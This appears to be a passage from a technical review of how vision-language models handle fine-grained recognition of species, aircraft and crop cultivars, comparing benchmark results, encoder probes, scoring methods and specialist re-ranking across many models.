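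*FishNet++* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, also from 2025, with yes-or-no questions about whether a picture showed a given species of fish. The model could reject a wrong species chosen at random, but it mostly answered "yes" when the wrong species resembled the right one.

Vision-language models can also follow a hint in the question over what the image shows. When Yu and colleagues added a misleading remark about which bird the image seemed to show, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 28.7% on yes-or-no questions, but only from 74.0% to 63.0% on multiple-choice questions. An ordinary image classifier receives no text, so a user's mistaken guess can't affect its answer.

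Vision-language models have trouble telling species apart partly because they misread the marks that distinguish them. InternVL3 identified a bird's eye colour 85% of the time but its tail shape only 10% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on colours (an average of 61.2% against 47.2%) and bill length (86.0% against 71.8%), but slightly worse on shapes (47.2% against 48.8%). Crowd workers supplied the reference answers, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers.

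### Features, connector or name

On FGVC-Aircraft, a language model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned to give short answers reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a linear probe on image features and 95.4% for a specialist network. The gap of nearly 13 points between the language model and the probe may reflect information lost between the image features and the written answer.

But the first two scores probably come from different networks. The short answers appear to be from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and a probe on LLaVA's own features scores only 62.5% on aircraft, so LLaVA's answers after fine-tuning beat the probe. They also beat it on birds, by 85.6% to 79.8%, and on dogs, cars and food. On these datasets, answering in words, once the model was trained for the task, lost no information that a linear classifier could have used. The poor result on aircraft is more likely due to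 a weak image encoder than to answering in words.

Aircraft in satellite images show the opposite pattern. A probe on the features of Qwen3-VL (2025) separated 27 aircraft types with 96.0% accuracy, but the model scored only 71.3% on multiple-choice questions about them. The features distinguished the types, but without training on this dataset the model could not reliably match them to their names. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely such specialised classes appear in pretraining data, and found that fine-tuning on the specialised images substantially improved the answers.

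The connector can also lose information. In LLaVA, a probe on the bird features scored 79.8% before the connector and 73.2% after it. This may be partly because captions in the connector's training data often use a general word, such as "bird", for a picture of a particular species. Retraining the connector with the exact names raised the score after it to 75.1%. After fine-tuning, though, the retrained version answered only slightly more of the bird questions correctly than the original (86.3% versus 85.6%), so the original connector can't have lost much information that the full model needed.

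General-purpose models match some class names to images much more accurately than others. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was close to 90% for some bird species and around 30% for others. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples per species, it did well on all of them, which suggests that the species it had done badly on were not intrinsically harder. The species names were almost absent from LLaVA's image training data, so Yu and colleagues think the unevenness came from the text used to train the underlying language model.

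Fine-tuning a general model on fine-grained images can make it worse at other tasks. A version of InternVL fell from 42.4% to 20.4% on questions about documents after further training on fine-grained images alone. Mixing the same images with general training data kept that score at 41.1%, and the model still named 83.8% of the birds correctly.

### Why a model can trail its own encoder

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared 15 multimodal language models from 2023 and 2024 with the encoders inside them. The tests used ImageNet and pictures of flowers, pets and food. Each question had five options, with the wrong ones chosen to be hard to rule out. Molmo, a 2024 model, averaged 68.4%, while the CLIP model that supplied its encoder scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL, also from 2024, was the best of the 15 but still trailed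 its encoder by 4.6 points.

Like BioCLIP 2, CLIP has a text encoder that was trained together with its image encoder. Developers who build a multimodal language model on CLIP keep the image encoder and discard the text encoder. The new model then has to relearn which features go with which names, sometimes from far fewer captions.

To find out which parts of the design matter, Ghosh and colleagues trained small models, changing one thing at a time. The table shows one series of these models. The last column is the average score on three tests of general questions about pictures.

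| Change, added to those above it | Fine-grained classes | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with no training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the connector on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Use a stronger language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Use a stronger image encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Train the language model on the captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |

The stronger language model improved results on both fine-grained and general questions. The last two changes added more than ten points on fine-grained classes but less than two on general questions, so a developer who used only general tests would have little reason to make them. Detailed captions written by people worked no better than captions scraped from the web, though each set had fewer than a million images.

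The best of these models scored 12 points lower than a version of Qwen2-VL with the same final stage of training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the amount of earlier training, which was about 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image) for Qwen2-VL and about 200 million for their model. They could not test this at full scale, and the two models also differ in design.

### How the question changes the score

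Imagine a model that always recognises a bird's genus but can only guess among the ten species in it. Its score depends almost entirely on the question:

| Question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Name the species | 10% |
| Choose from four species of the same genus | 25% |
| Is it this species? (half the names are wrong, all from the same genus) | 50% |
| Choose from four species of different genera | 100% |

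Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were the classes that a trained network most often confuses with the right one than when they were chosen at random.

They also tried giving the models all 1,000 class names, and asking for a name with no list. In the strict version of the list test, an answer counts only if it exactly matches a name on the list. In the lenient version, a text encoder turns the answer and the class names into lists of numbers and assigns any unlisted answer to the closest name. The test without a list always uses this matching. These are the results with their corrected labels:

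| Model | List, strict | List, lenient | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |

When unlisted answers were matched to the class with the closest name, LLaVA-OneVision's score rose by almost 18 points with no change to the model, and it went from far behind InternVL3.5 to slightly ahead of it. Earlier studies that counted every unlisted answer as an error therefore understated what some models could recognise. The matching can also be too generous, because a vague answer such as "tern" is assigned to whichever tern has the closest name and will sometimes be right by luck.

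Scoring and wrong labels accounted for some of the reported gap between vision-language models and trained classifiers, but GPT-4o still trailed the best trained network after both corrections. ImageNet is also a fairly easy test for vision-language models because most of its classes have everyday names.

### Naming species without a list

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that they were much worse at naming an organism's species than its broader groups. The models named organisms at several levels in the Bio-VQA benchmark, which has 100,000 images from ten groups such as birds, arachnids and mosses. Their average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum (the broadest level), 38.2% for the family, 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the scientific name.

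The best general-purpose vision-language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, got 26.9% of the scientific names right. The newer and much larger Qwen3-VL-32B got 24.4%, and BioCLIP 2 got 54.4%. BioCLIP 2 had an advantage because the pictures came from the collection it had trained on, and because it chose from a list of names while the language models had to produce them. Greater size helped mostly with broad groups. InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters scored 18.7 points higher than the 8-billion version on taxonomic class (the level of birds or insects), but only 6.5 points higher on scientific name.

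Models averaged 3.9% accuracy when they had to produce the common name and 64.5% when they chose it from four options. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information but can't retrieve it unprompted. That may be partly right, but the wrong options came from anywhere in the same taxonomic class. A picture of a duck might come with the names of one duck, an owl and two finches, so a model could choose correctly by recognising only that the bird is a duck.

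*AgriTaxon* uses harder multiple-choice questions. It covers 7,432 kinds of crop, livestock, pest and weed, and draws the three wrong options from the species whose text descriptions are most similar to the correct answer's, though these species may not look alike. The table shows results for five of the 14 models tested.

| Model | Released | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 82.5% | 51.2% |
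| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | February 2026 | 79.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | September 2025 | 68.4% | 27.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 60.4% | 14.7% |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If Gemini 3 Pro identified a share $k$ of the images correctly and guessed the rest, its score with four options would be $k + (1-k)/4$, which makes $k$ about 77%, still well above 51.2%. Strict matching of names doesn't explain the gap either, because the answers in the last column were graded by a language model that accepted synonyms and agreed with experts 98% of the time. Without this grading, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 33.4% instead of 48.1%.

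People examined 75 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. In 63% of them the model had confused related species, and in 13% its answer was unrelated to the right one. In most of the rest, the answer was missing, garbled or too general, such as "horse" for a Swiss Warmblood. Gemini 3 Pro does far better here than any model did on RealBirdID. Lawrence and colleagues found that no model named more than 17% of the answerable birds in that test, but it consists entirely of genera that people also struggle with.

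### Comparing pictures without names

A test can remove the problem of names by having a model compare pictures. Wang and Zhang did this with soybean and cotton leaves from the SoyLocal (or SoyLoc) and Cotton80 collections. They gave each model three example photographs of every cultivar, labelled only with numbers, and asked which number a new leaf belonged to. The four models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, all released between late 2025 and early 2026.

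With three cultivars to choose from, the models averaged 82.4% on soybeans, compared with 63.9% for human experts, and 63.5% on cotton, compared with 66.7% for the experts. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, the best of the four models on the harder versions.

| Choice of | GPT-5.4 | Human experts | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 soybean cultivars | 51.7% | 32.5% | 63.3% |
| 50 soybean cultivars | 20.4% | 12.8% | 62.0% |
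| 10 cotton cultivars | 39.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 50 cotton cultivars | 12.4% | 14.0% | 52.7% |

The scores for 50 cultivars are rough because GPT-5.4 had only three rounds of that test, but the gap is large. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the labelled images, while GPT-5.4 could only compare the new leaf with its examples.

Wang and Zhang attribute the errors to the image encoders. That is plausible for leaves that differ mainly in their veins, but the language model may instead handle large numbers of images poorly, since it is given 150 example photographs when choosing among 50 cultivars. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A linear probe on the encoder's features would, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5.4's encoder.

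They also repeated the test on crows and cormorants, with and without the real species names. The names made no statistically significant difference for any model, but the tests were too small to rule out a real effect. On three species of cormorant, Gemini 3 Flash gained 10 points and Qwen3.5 lost 5. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, averaging between 74% and 91% whether they did well or badly.

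Bio-VQA includes another comparison without names. It puts two photographs side by side and asks whether they show the same animal, for example the same leopard or whale shark. In the hard version, Rayeed and colleagues paired different animals that looked as alike as possible, and pictures of one animal that looked as different as possible. They scored the answers with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) ,$$

where $H$ is the share of same-animal pairs that the model labels "same", $F$ is the share of different-animal pairs that it labels "same", and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives zero. A model that answers "same" for 60% of the same-animal pairs and 80% of the others gets 0.25 − 0.84, or −0.59.

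On the hard pairs, 17 of the 18 models scored below zero, evidently because they judged by pose, light and background, which were misleading in these pairs. But MegaDescriptor, a network trained to recognise individual animals, did just as badly on its hard zebra pairs, scoring −0.97, so this doesn't show that general models are worse than specialists. On randomly chosen pairs, which make a fairer comparison, MegaDescriptor scored 0.73 on zebras and the language models averaged 0.39, though the best two language models beat MegaDescriptor.

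### Correcting a specialist's shortlist

A vision-language model can improve a specialist classifier's answers even when it is less accurate than the specialist. In *Surely Large Multimodal Models (Don't) Excel in Visual Species Recognition?*, Liu, Basu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small specialist network on 16 photographs per species for each of five collections: birds, fungi, insects, weeds and molluscs. The specialist's accuracy averaged 59.2%. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 21.2% when it had to produce the species name and 35.6% when it could choose from a list of all the names in the collection. The list raised its accuracy on the 20 weeds from 17.0% to 78.1%, close to the specialist's 80.7%, but didn't help with the 196 fungi.

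Since the language model did best with few options, Liu and colleagues used the specialist model to narrow them down. For each photograph, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the specialist model's top five species, its confidence in each, and some labelled pictures of them. Qwen2.5-VL then re-ranked the five. This raised accuracy by about six points on average, with no further training.

The gain depends on two quantities. Let $s$ be the share of photographs for which the shortlist contains the right species, and $r$ the share of those for which the language model picks it. The combined accuracy is $s \times r$, which beats the specialist's own accuracy $a$ only if

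$$r > \frac{a}{s} .$$

Suppose the specialist is right 60% of the time and its shortlist contains the right species 85% of the time. When the shortlist contains the right species, the language model has to choose it at least 71% of the time, or the combination will be less accurate than the specialist alone. If the specialist is right 93% of the time and its shortlist contains the right species 99% of the time, that threshold rises to 94%. The six-point gain came from a small specialist with few training images, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors for the language model to correct.

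Written descriptions might help a model identify species whose appearance it hasn't learned. *Neural Catalog* (2025) searches a collection of species summaries for those that best fit a photograph, then gives them and the photograph to a language model, which predicts the species.

### Newer models

None of these tests of similar classes includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, all released in 2026, so the scores above don't show the limit of what language models can do now. Progress on related tasks has been quick. The questions in *PUMA* (2026), a benchmark about Poland, require both looking at a picture and knowing something about its subject. On pictures of geography and the environment, Claude Fable 5 scored 85% and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62%. If knowledge of rare names has improved as much, the gap in accuracy between choosing a species from four options and naming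 it unaided may already be much smaller.

Models may be improving more slowly at fine visual detail. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in November on 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining objects and marking what has changed between two pictures. The models had to draw the result by writing a program that could not access the image. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 65.2 points out of 100. All ten models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 14 to 36 points higher on rough content than on exact placement. A model could fail at this kind of drawing and still notice the black tip on a tern's bill, so the result is weak evidence of how well models tell lookalike species apart. A more direct check would be to give the new models the same-genus questions on which InternVL3 scored 61%, using photographs taken after those models' training ended.
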